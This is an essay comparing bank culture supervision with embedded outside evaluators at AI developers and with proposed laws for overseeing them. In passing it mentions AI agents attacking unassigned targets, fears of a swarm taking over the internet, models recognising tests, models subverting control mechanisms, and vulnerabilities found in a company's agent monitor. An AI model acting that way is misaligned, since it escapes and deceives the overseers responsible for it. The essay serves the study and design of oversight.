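# What an AI regulator would need to supervise safety culture as bank supervisors do

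## What bank culture supervision consists of and what it rests on

Bank supervisors are public officials who continuously oversee individual banks. They can demand information that a bank does not publish, and they have discretion over what to do with it. Most of their work concerns loans, cash and controls. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators in the Netherlands, Australia, Singapore and elsewhere have also practised culture supervision, which examines how people in a bank make decisions, whether staff speak up, how managers respond to bad news, and why they behave as they do. Banks call the subject of this supervision risk culture. Hazardous industries call it safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with speed or profit.

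In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. He cited as precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. How far the comparison holds depends on what bank supervisors do all year and what enables them to do it.

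### Why rules are not enough

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces supervision to two elements: powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at a new product before it goes on sale and ask for changes when a pattern worries them. They can do this without suspecting anyone of an offence, whereas an official who enforces a rule has to establish that a firm broke it. Supervisors may respond with informal advice, a formal demand or, at the strongest, a legal order.

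Officials have so much latitude because bank regulation tries to limit the risk that a bank will fail. Nobody can measure that risk directly, as Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Regulators therefore rely on stand-ins they can measure. The main one is the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses fall on them first. In a simplified example, a bank has €100 million of loans, with €8 million funded by shareholders and €92 million by depositors. If €5 million of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the depositors lose nothing. If the regulator raises the requirement from 8 to 10 per cent before any loans go bad, the bank must replace €2 million of deposits with owners' money or shrink its lending to €80 million.

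The measures that bank rules use as proxies for risk can stop tracking it. Outsiders find it hard to see into a bank's balance sheet, and a risky product can grow quickly before the rules change. Tarullo therefore gives supervisors the job of spotting activities that undermine the rules' limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends it. This takes judgement. Most of what supervisors tell a bank has no legal force, but banks usually act on it.

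### One year at a large bank

Each of the largest US banks has a dedicated team of supervisors who watch it continuously. Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, described the routine in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). It begins with a plan, for which specialists argue for including their own subjects and committees narrow the list. Most priorities carry over from the year before.

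Suppose that the plan for a bank includes lending on office buildings. Through the winter the team monitors the bank by reading its risk reports and the work of its internal auditors, and by meeting managers. The reports show that office lending has grown by a third and that the auditors have twice postponed their review of it. These findings justify an examination, which is a structured review using documents, interviews, observation and tests. An examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, by Hsu's account, and nearly every assessment that supervisors make of a bank comes from one. The examiners request loan files and committee minutes, ask follow-up questions, redo a sample of the property valuations and interview the lending staff. They then do a good deal of drafting and redrafting, since they must support each assessment with analysis and documents.

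In early summer the bank receives a letter of supervisory findings, which are formal statements that something is deficient and must be corrected. One finding might be that the bank approves office loans on valuations more than a year old. The bank replies with a plan, a deadline and the name of the executive responsible. In the autumn the supervisory team checks whether the new valuations exist and also whether loan officers use them. If the bank leaves the finding open for long enough, the supervisors can escalate to an enforcement order.

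The supervisors also rate the bank. US agencies use a system called CAMELS, which scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5. A poor score can make it harder for a bank to get the regulatory approval it needs to merge or open branches. Both the letter and the rating are largely confidential by law. Supervisors sometimes examine the same question at several banks at once, in a horizontal review, to see which bank stands out.

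American regulators are now cutting this routine back. Campbell (2026), in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*, reports that the federal agencies' joint council has proposed reshaping CAMELS. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has defended a rule that narrows what examiners may criticise. Its stated aim is to focus oversight, not weaken it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap such policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An AI regulator that copied bank supervision in late 2026 would have to specify which version it was copying.

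### What culture supervision adds

The office-loan example doesn't explain why the auditors twice postponed their review. They may have been short of staff, or the head of lending may have been a favourite of the chief executive, and everyone remembered what had happened to the last auditor who insisted on a review. In an ordinary examination, examiners would record the delay and ask for the review, but they might never learn the reason for the delay.

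The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, developed a method for supervising culture. According to a contributor to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of unattributed accounts by people with experience of supervision, the effort grew out of the financial crisis, which taught supervisors that employees' behaviour greatly affects a bank's soundness and that they had to look beyond structure and procedure. In outline, the Dutch supervisors review documents, survey staff, interview directors and managers, and sit in on board meetings. They then write a diagnosis of how people behave and why, and discuss it with the board.

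At the invented bank, the minutes of eighteen months of board meetings might record no objection to office lending. The survey might show that risk staff feel less free to speak than lending staff do. In interviews, three directors each admit to private doubts but assume that the others are content. An observer at the next meeting notices that the chief executive opens every item by giving an opinion. Nobody has broken a rule, but the supervisors conclude that directors mistake one another's silence for agreement and that the order of speaking keeps them silent. The board might respond by having the chief executive speak last and asking one director to argue the opposing case, and the supervisors would return to check whether anything had changed.

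The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) works in a similar way. Its teams compare interviews with board members, managers and staff against focus groups, online surveys and documents, then track what the firm does about the results. Each source has a weakness that another can expose. For instance, minutes leave out the messier parts of a discussion, and people guard their words in front of an official. APRA also piloted a staff survey at several institutions to build a benchmark for comparing firms' answers.

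There is little evidence that any of this prevents failures. One contributor to the Starling Insights collection credits the study of behaviour with predictive power, but offers no figures. Supervisors have no agreed definition of culture, and a former official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore recalls that firms saw the assessments as subjective and resisted them. Another contributor to Starling Insights describes firms treating the subject as window-dressing to placate the supervisor. A former official at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, avoided the problem of definition by asking how a firm talks about new opportunities, how it enforces accountability, and how it responds when things go wrong, especially with its most successful people. These questions concern conduct, and an examiner can collect evidence on each.

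Prosecutors have made less use of culture than supervisors have. Since 2001, Australian criminal law has allowed prosecutors to establish a company's guilt by proving that its culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a contributor speaking in 2025 said they had never brought a case on that ground.

### The four supports

Culture supervision rests on a continuing relationship with the firm, legal rights of access, sanctions, and specialist staff.

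Without the relationship, officials would see a single board meeting, for which everybody has prepared. A team that stays can tell whether the chief executive still speaks last a year later. Staying also has drawbacks. Before 2008, Hsu recalls, each bank's team had considerable autonomy, and many teams believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank responded with committees and standard procedures, which made the teams more consistent but slower.

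Without legal access, the firm sets the terms on which outsiders learn about it. Voluntary agreements can still give outsiders substantial access. Evaluators saw sensitive internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. A critic, SE Gyges (2026), adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company can dismiss the evaluators, while nobody can opt out of oversight that the law requires. Banks also have secrets, but the law lets their supervisors read them, and the supervisors keep them confidential, so a dispute about publication need not become a dispute about access.

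Supervisors' advice carries weight because sanctions back it, and the OCC's early history shows why those sanctions need to vary in severity. As Tarullo recounts, an 1863 law let the OCC close a national bank that broke the statute. An examiner who found merely reckless lending could demand a change. If the bank refused, the OCC had legal recourse only if the bank had also broken the statute and the head of the agency was willing to close it. Closure could do more harm, by reducing local credit, than the offence itself. Congress later added intermediate sanctions, letting the agencies remove officials and order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices in 1966, and impose fines in 1978.

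Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of banking law and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, compared bank examiners with the evaluators in Amodei's plan. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported her remarks to CNBC in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*. Resident examiners can tell a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes of management and in extreme cases close it. The proposed evaluators could investigate and report but could not stop a model's training or release. Hill said that if AI companies choose their evaluators, control what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

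Of the things culture supervision rests on, specialist staff are the hardest for a legislature to create by passing a law. An official of the Singapore authority remarks that culture work relies on long conversations with employees, which is rather different from what inspectors are used to. An ordinary inspector given this work will probably fall back on a checklist, because a checklist is easy to defend afterwards. Hsu lists fear of mistakes, and the reliance on checklists it causes, among the main obstacles to good supervision. Tarullo worries that agencies' efforts to standardise the work discourage the judgement that justifies having supervisors at all. Wills adds that supervisors more easily become deferential where firms can pay far higher salaries than the state.

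A regulator can have all four supports and still fail. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed in the spring of 2023, when the supervisory system was well equipped. Tarullo reads the reviews of the failures as suggesting that supervisory shortcomings had lasted for several years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties.

### Where AI developers differ from banks

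A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, sometimes together with their annual revenue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and most lists of frontier developers would add Elon Musk's xAI and a few Chinese companies.

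The first difficulty is that so few companies are on that list. A bank supervisor who finds that risk staff at one bank are afraid to speak can ask whether the same is true at twenty others. With four or five companies, there is hardly a normal range against which to recognise an outlier, and each company could guess which rival any "anonymous" comparison described.

Bank examiners can test a sample of a bank's thousands of similar loans, but many of the decisions that matter at an AI developer happen only once, such as whether to start a training run, believe a reassuring test result, or let staff use a new model months before the public sees it. Hsu thinks the annual plan served bank supervisors well enough because banking changed little for a long time. AI research changes within a quarter. An AI regulator would have to decide what examiners should sample in place of loans, and how often.

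Bank supervisors and bankers argue about how much risk is too much, but both know what a bad loan is, and losses eventually appear. People who know AI well disagree about whether the gravest dangers are close. Amodei points to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them, and fears that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from the main developers, told CNBC that the team had not seen the feared combination of covert behaviour and unprecedented ability. An examiner judging whether a company listens to its dissenters will meet both views among the staff, and may first have to decide which is right.

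Finally, an AI developer has no capital requirement for a supervisor to raise. For banks, the requirement gives supervisors a penalty they can adjust by degrees, by demanding extra capital from a badly run bank. It also provides a rough public answer to how safe is safe enough. Tarullo notes that before such rules multiplied, supervisors' own policy was the de facto answer. An AI supervisor would begin in that earlier position, with a risk it could not measure and no agreed number to stand in for it. It would also need another way to penalize a developer's owners for a weak safety culture before an accident happened.

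## What outside evaluators can already do inside AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI already let outsiders work on their premises, and government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union obtain models or documents from several developers by agreement. These arrangements cover some of what a bank supervisor does. Distinguishing between testing a model and examining the company that built it helps show how much.

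### Testing a model and examining a company

Most outside evaluation has consisted of model tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer system or planning a laboratory procedure, and measure how far it gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and later the final candidates for release. It said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with private evaluators.

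A test of this kind can show that a model is dangerous, but not what the company did when somebody said so. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model misses much else. Some of the gravest risks may arise during internal deployment, when a developer's staff use a model inside the company, often long before its public release. Many risks also depend on the procedures, controls and norms around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how people respond to alarming behaviour. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence than it seems. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than any final test, so no such test could have caught it. Apollo recommends embedded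 evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposed.

Outside evaluators have also tested AI companies' safeguards, which is something like a bank examiner's test of controls. In October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, each lent a staff member for three weeks to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March.

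METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early this year went further towards examining companies. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. This resembles a bank supervisor's horizontal review, but METR set out to assess what the models could do and whether the controls would hold, not whether people inside the companies felt able to speak up.

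### METR inside Anthropic

The six METR employees who started work at Anthropic in October have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The fullest account of these conditions is *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend.

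The six METR evaluators do not have access to a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material, and the internal architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might accidentally disclose it, and because it seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, Anthropic staff can share it with explicit approval. The evaluators work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them apart from its other employees, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

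Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the bottom tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require them to remove information in categories it has defined in advance. They may then tell readers whether they thought a removal was justified. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has the same publication rights as the middle tier but much deeper access.

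Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But it decides whether a given passage falls into one of the protected categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. As a safeguard, METR has the right to tell readers how much access it had. It used a similar right in November to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of its key evidence.

Until this autumn, the terms for outside evaluators were more restrictive. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

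The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of the report left them with a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public version would have, and they urged the company to release four of the points it had withheld. This is fair evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company that holds a veto, but it is only one review, and the company accepted it.

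A document review can also be thorough. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, examined the chemical and biological section of an earlier Anthropic report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. Anthropic had the right to refuse or redact that review too.

Who should pay for outside evaluation is unsettled. Anthropic would like the money to come eventually from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so it is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. It is also discussing a trial with METR and other nonprofits in which the nonprofits would cover part of the cost. It is aiming for a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

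### Four pilots at OpenAI

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same kind of employee-like access. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own narrow scope.

Of the outside evaluators, Apollo Research has the most people inside AI developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Two public reports will follow.

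*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and what it was unable to assess. Apollo calls this right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal.

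A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule makes sense because a casual remark may be wrong, and a company has some claim to correct it before publication. But it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that culture supervision depends on most.

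METR has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can sample saved versions of the model, read records of what the model did and check what the monitors flagged. There is a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.

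Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest stay. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

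Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies what happens inside a model when it processes information. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use them to improve training, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, so a regulator can leave Goodfire out of the comparison with supervision.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that the pilots fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI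 replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily letting in capable critics but judges the September promise unmet.

### What governments obtain by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models mostly by voluntary agreement. CAISI, then under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These allowed for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it now has agreements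 with most of the leading American developers.

Both institutes mainly get to test models. The company benefits because government testers may know more than its own staff about weapons or cyberattacks, and the government gets early warning of what new models can do. But officials who test a model before launch learn little about the argument inside the company over whether to launch it.

The European Union's AI Office is backed by the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and fine their providers. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to send the Office their safety frameworks, which set out which AI capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them, and a report on each model that poses the gravest risks. They also commit to promoting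 a "healthy risk culture", and the Code lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling comfortable raising concerns. Of the government arrangements, this comes closest to culture supervision, but the company would run the survey itself, and the Code does not require outsiders to interview anyone.

Governments also draw on the same small group of specialists as the companies do. METR belongs to the American institute's consortium. It also partners with the British institute, which is one of its funders, and advises the AI Office on loss-of-control risks under a paid contract.

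### How the arrangements compare with bank supervision

Bank supervision relies on the supervisor's relationship with the bank, its access, its sanctions and its staff. The corresponding questions about an AI evaluator are who can end the arrangement, who sets the scope of its access, what follows a bad finding, and who pays for its staff.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who can end it | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
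|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, outside the categories Anthropic has closed | Anthropic or METR | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and tokens | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | The two agreed on four questions | Ends after four months | OpenAI provides tools and computing | Two public reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Ends with the agreed assessments | METR's donors; OpenAI provides access and tokens | METR publishes, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
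| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI decides each request for access | Ends after six weeks | Transluce; OpenAI provides computing and desks | Public report on released models; full report to a board committee |
| UK institute and CAISI | Institute and company together | Either side | Government | Officials advise the company |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code | A signatory can leave the Code but not the Act | Company writes the reports; the EU funds the Office | The Commission can use its powers under the Act |

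METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest on access and on duration, with no announced end date. The OpenAI pilots are time-limited, which is a bigger problem for assessing culture than for testing a model, because an assessor who leaves after six weeks cannot check a year later whether a promised change lasted. However, Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Every private arrangement is weakest in the last column. None of the evaluators can require a company to respond to a finding or to correct it by a set date. Publication can still hurt a company, because customers, investors and legislators read the reports. That pressure will be stronger for a dramatic finding about a model than for a slow decline in how managers treat people who raise doubts, which is the kind of problem a culture supervisor looks for.

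Transluce will send the report to OpenAI's board committee, a more promising channel because the committee could in principle press the executives for a response. But the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is not exercising the oversight that the company's restructuring agreements called for. If the group is right, the committee may not use the report.

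### The dispute over METR's independence

SE Gyges argued in September, when Anthropic had announced its plan but not the terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. The most serious charge is that METR lacks independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks METR would fail a similar test.

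METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. The critic SE Gyges considers these tokens worth millions of dollars, and also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. SE Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up but concedes there is no proof.

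The other objection, besides Anthropic's freedom to dismiss its evaluators, is METR's size. METR had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands.

METR's published disclosures address part of this criticism. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its research, evaluations and engineering. It accepts no funding from the companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in each assessment. It also has more money than the criticism implies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which could pay for a much larger staff.

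Anthropic's October terms also meet some of the objections by giving METR an enforceable contract and the right to publish without approval. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but these conditions do not cover personal ties such as friendships and shared offices. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

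SE Gyges is right about authority, since a contract that protects METR's freedom to publish gives METR no power over what Anthropic does next. The arrangement is still useful as a source of information about models and safeguards, and METR has already produced criticism that the public would not otherwise have had. But METR lacks the legal standing to substitute for a supervisor, and better funding would not change that.

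### If staff are afraid to raise concerns

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tells an outside evaluator that her team no longer reports odd model behaviour in the weeks before a launch, because they saw the last colleague who did so get taken off the project. The outcome depends on where she works and whom she tells.

At Anthropic she can talk to the METR team fairly freely, because the company encourages it. METR could look for traces of the problem in internal systems, such as a drop in reports before each launch, and publish what it found. A remark about fear doesn't fall into any of the protected categories that Anthropic has given as examples. But if the company's lawyers had investigated the colleague's removal, their file would be privileged and METR could not see it. Only a few people would know the story, so publishing it might reveal who had talked, and METR would have to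 weigh that risk against the public's interest. METR's expertise is in measuring models, and it would have no ready method for finding out whether one frightened team is typical.

The same conversation might never start at OpenAI. If the researcher is not on the pre-approved list, Apollo must involve the company first, and a researcher who fears her managers is unlikely to want that. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen to her but can't publish her account without OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. Fear is hard to prove without other people's testimony, which the same rule covers, or their messages, which Apollo cannot read. Asking OpenAI to attest to her account could also identify her. Apollo would most likely include only a cautious sentence in its report, perhaps under the question of whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, noting that staff may not report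 everything they see.

METR's team at OpenAI could discover and publicly report that the monitors had missed something in the training run without learning that someone had noticed it and kept quiet. Transluce might do a little better if the problem affected the tests it is reviewing, because its unredacted report goes to the board committee. The announced terms don't require the committee to act on that report.

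The British and American institutes would probably not hear an employee's concerns, since they mostly deal with the staff who arrange the tests. In Europe, she could use the confidential whistleblower channel that the Commission opened in 2025, and the AI Office could ask the company for the staff surveys that the Code mentions. But a team that has learned to keep quiet may well give reassuring answers, particularly if its employer runs the survey.

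Dutch-style bank supervisors would treat her remark as a lead. They would interview others on her team and on competing teams, give the board a diagnosis that named no one, and return later to see whether reports had increased.

OpenAI already has a written standard for judging such a case. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, and it expects managers to listen, pass concerns on promptly and make people feel safe speaking up. An examiner would want to know how many people had used the policy in the past year and where they work now. OpenAI has not asked any of its four assessors to find this out.

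## Creating a continuing relationship: who is covered, by what legal hook, at whose cost

Banks accept permanent supervision because they cannot do business without the state. A company needs a government licence, called a charter, to take deposits. In the United States, the FDIC insures each depositor for up to $250,000, so people are willing to leave money in a bank they know little about. A bank that runs short of cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve. Because the government carries part of the bank's risk, it sends supervisors to monitor that risk. A bank that refused to admit examiners could lose its charter and its insurance, and most depositors would soon leave.

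AI developers have no bargain with the government like the one that banks have. They need no licence to train a model in the United States, their customers have no insured balances, and no central bank stands ready to lend to them. Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators under contracts the companies helped write. To keep examiners in place without a company's consent, a legislature has to create a legal hook, a rule that makes supervision a condition of something the company wants to do.

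### A ban with a condition attached

Wills proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The prohibition would serve the same purpose as a bank charter. Developers would first send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could follow up on anything that worried them and observe internal meetings. At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

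This hook suits culture supervision because the relationship begins before there is a finished model to test and lasts as long as the company keeps training. It also gives officials wide discretion over a lawful business. Wills accepts that they may use it arbitrarily and that companies may not know how to comply. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore sets a strict test. Governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier developers pass. For culture supervision, the last condition is the hardest to establish, because there is little evidence that supervising culture prevents bank failures.

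A ban is also a poor threat against partial cooperation. If a developer lets examiners in but answers their questions slowly and badly, few ministers would stop a training run worth billions of dollars over it, and the developer knows this. The OCC had the same trouble in the nineteenth century, when it could close a bank or do very little. The threat of a ban gets examiners admitted, but a regulator also needs smaller penalties for poor cooperation.

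### Which companies the rule should catch

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a plan for federal regulation published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. It would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A company can work out for itself whether it is covered, much as it can with a tax threshold. No official has to designate it, so officials have no chance to favour or punish a company by deciding whether it counts.

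The operation count is the weak part of this rule. The group concedes that more efficient methods may let a model trained with less computing match today's best, and would have the regulator review the threshold at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such thresholds were already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

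The computing used to train a model is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run that crashed, or try a technique that turns out to be useless, and it is unclear which of this computing belongs in the total. If a model above the threshold helps to design a better architecture, and the company uses that architecture to train a small model, the law has to specify whether it covers the small one. Companies have an incentive to choose whichever interpretation keeps them under the threshold.

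Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies rather than models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The list of companies spending that much changes far more slowly than the models do, and officials without technical training can keep track of it. Financial regulators similarly supervise the bank, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators concentrate on approving the drug, because a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes riskier through its maker's later actions.

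For anyone interested in culture, the better argument for supervising companies rather than models is that some risks have nothing to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm carelessly, fail to vet new staff who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to restrain it. An examiner responsible for the company could ask about any of this from the start, but one responsible only for its models would struggle to justify the questions.

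A developer might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries so that none crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts have long had ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few candidates for coverage the split would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to companies far below any spending threshold, they think the largest developers would still need their own regime, but they admit to having no very good answer for everyone else.

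A law can use computing power to decide which companies it covers and then supervise everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a reasonable intermediate step, and the August blueprint comes close to it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation also hopes to move eventually to a definition based on what models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. That could undermine a culture supervisor, which is trying to protect developers' willingness to look for bad news. A test based on spending, including planned spending, avoids this problem.

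### New York's registration rule

New York has come closest to giving a financial regulator charge of AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's new rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, and suggests that the department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

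The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This has the same structure as the hook that Wills describes, but the developer only has to file and pay. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the company renews it every two years. The office also receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal deployment. It can adopt rules, including rules that require more reporting, but the Act gives it no power to inspect premises, interview staff or sit in on meetings.

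The penalty for staying outside is also weak. The office can charge a company the levy it owes plus $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of these fines would come to $365,000, for a company that by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can sue for more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and last month announced a unit to do so, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

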